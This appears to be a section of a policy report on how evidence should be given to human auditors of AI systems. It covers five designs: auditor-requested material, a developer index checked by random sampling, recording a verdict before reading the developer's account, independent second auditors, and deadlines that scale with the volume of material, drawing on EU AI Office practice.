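The way auditors receive material can improve or degrade their judgement, whoever does the audit. Five design choices address the failures seen in other fields. Most of the evidence for these choices comes from other tasks, so applying it to human auditors of AI systems is always an inference.

| Design | Closest evidence | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
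| The auditor requests material instead of receiving it in bulk | Trainee teachers judged better when researchers restricted the available information | Handicappers who chose their own variables still became overconfident |
| The developer supplies an index and a short argument for each claim | A structured restatement of the facts restored a warning's influence on a language model | Not tested on people; the restatement may have been too influential |
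| The auditor records a verdict before reading the developer's account | People who estimated prices before seeing a model's prediction were no worse off for seeing its workings | The researchers also shortened the practice session |
| Two auditors judge the same file separately | Averaging forecasts reduced error by about an eighth | The gain shrinks when judges share mistakes |
| Time and computing power grow with the file | Auditors under time pressure missed signs of fraud outside their main task | Time pressure also helped some auditors ignore irrelevant papers |

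The EU code provides a precedent for a right to request material. Developers must keep records of their main safety decisions, but don't have to gather them in one place until the AI Office asks. The office can therefore obtain the records without first having to read all of them. However, nobody can request a document they don't know exists.

An index reduces that problem, but the developer writes it and may leave records out. The auditor can check it by drawing records at random from the company's systems and seeing whether the index covers them. If the index omits 5 per cent of the relevant records, a random sample of 60 of them will include at least one omitted record 95 per cent of the time. If it omits only one in a thousand, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. Random checks are therefore likely to expose a careless or heavily edited index, but they will usually miss a single omitted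 memo.

The index should lead to the kind of concise safety case that Haddon-Cave wanted, with the strongest evidence for and against each claim. Auditors at the second of Brundage and colleagues' levels would check most or all of that safety case against the underlying records. Without that check, a clear safety case could do more harm than a confusing one, because it would be easier to believe.

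The Commission already limits the length of one kind of submission. A developer that faces a fine may answer the preliminary findings in at most 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, which still allows roughly 39,000 words. Annexes don't count towards the limit if they contain only evidence and are proportionate in number and length. The rule is a useful pattern for audits too, because it restricts how much the developer may argue without reducing the Commission's access to the model.

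Auditors can record a first verdict before reading the developer's results, which adapts the forensic method of releasing information in stages. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend registering the questions, measurements and criteria for success before the results are known. This prevents auditors from changing the threshold afterwards, but it doesn't stop them from reading the developer's conclusion before recording their own verdict.

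Under current European practice, evaluators could easily learn the developer's findings before they start their own tests, which is the wrong order. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards before asking for access. Evaluators under the code also receive the results of past evaluations, but the code doesn't specify when. Both kinds of information can save an evaluator from repeating work or testing the wrong version. The AI Office could still have one group of experts hold the dialogue while another starts testing with only the technical facts it needs.

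Using two auditors at the first level would double the estimated cost, from $300,000–$600,000 to $600,000–$1.2 million, and the developer's staff would have to answer two sets of questions. In return, a regulator would learn how much the verdict depends on the auditor. The code already lists agreement between human raters as one possible sign of a sound evaluation, but it neither requires nor recommends a second evaluator.

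Comparing two separate searches can also give a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. For example, if one auditor finds ten faults and a second finds eight, including four of the first one's ten, the second has found 40 per cent of the first auditor's faults. If the second auditor finds faults in general at the same rate, those eight are 40 per cent of a total of about 20. Together the two have found 14, so about six remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of animal populations. The estimate is too low if both auditors find the easy faults and miss the hard ones, as auditors with the same training and tools probably would, so six is better read as a minimum.

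For the last design, an audit contract could link the deadline to the amount of material. If a team can review 200 records a day and receives 2,000 new ones two days before the deadline, it has ten days of work left. The contract could extend the deadline automatically, or let the auditors set the late material aside and say so in their report. Similarly, the Commission already doesn't have to consider a developer's answers to its preliminary findings if they arrive after the deadline. Auditors should decide for themselves whether to consider late material, since it may include an honest admission of a fault.

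More computing power lets auditors process a larger file, but people still have to check the software's output. The Hugging Face investigators had too little time to use all the output from their AI readers. Auditors therefore need a budget for people to check the output that matches their budget for computing power.

If a rule caps the size of the file, a developer can leave out a damaging page and blame the cap. Even a well-meaning developer would tend to cut the material that seems least important to its own staff, and a fault that nobody has recognised will look unimportant. This is a decisive objection to letting the developer shorten the evidence, but it has much less force if the cap applies only to the developer's argument and the auditor decides which underlying records to open.

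Auditors can also filter badly, for example by searching only for familiar risks or relying on an AI reader that is biased toward the system under audit. But an auditor who filters badly can go back to the full records, and so can a second auditor who doubts the result. Neither can do this if the developer filtered the records first. Auditors can control the filtering only if they have access to the records, so they need a remedy when a developer refuses a request. Brundage and colleagues propose quick independent mediation for disputes. If the developer still has no good reason for refusing, they would have the auditor draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do when a client withholds evidence.
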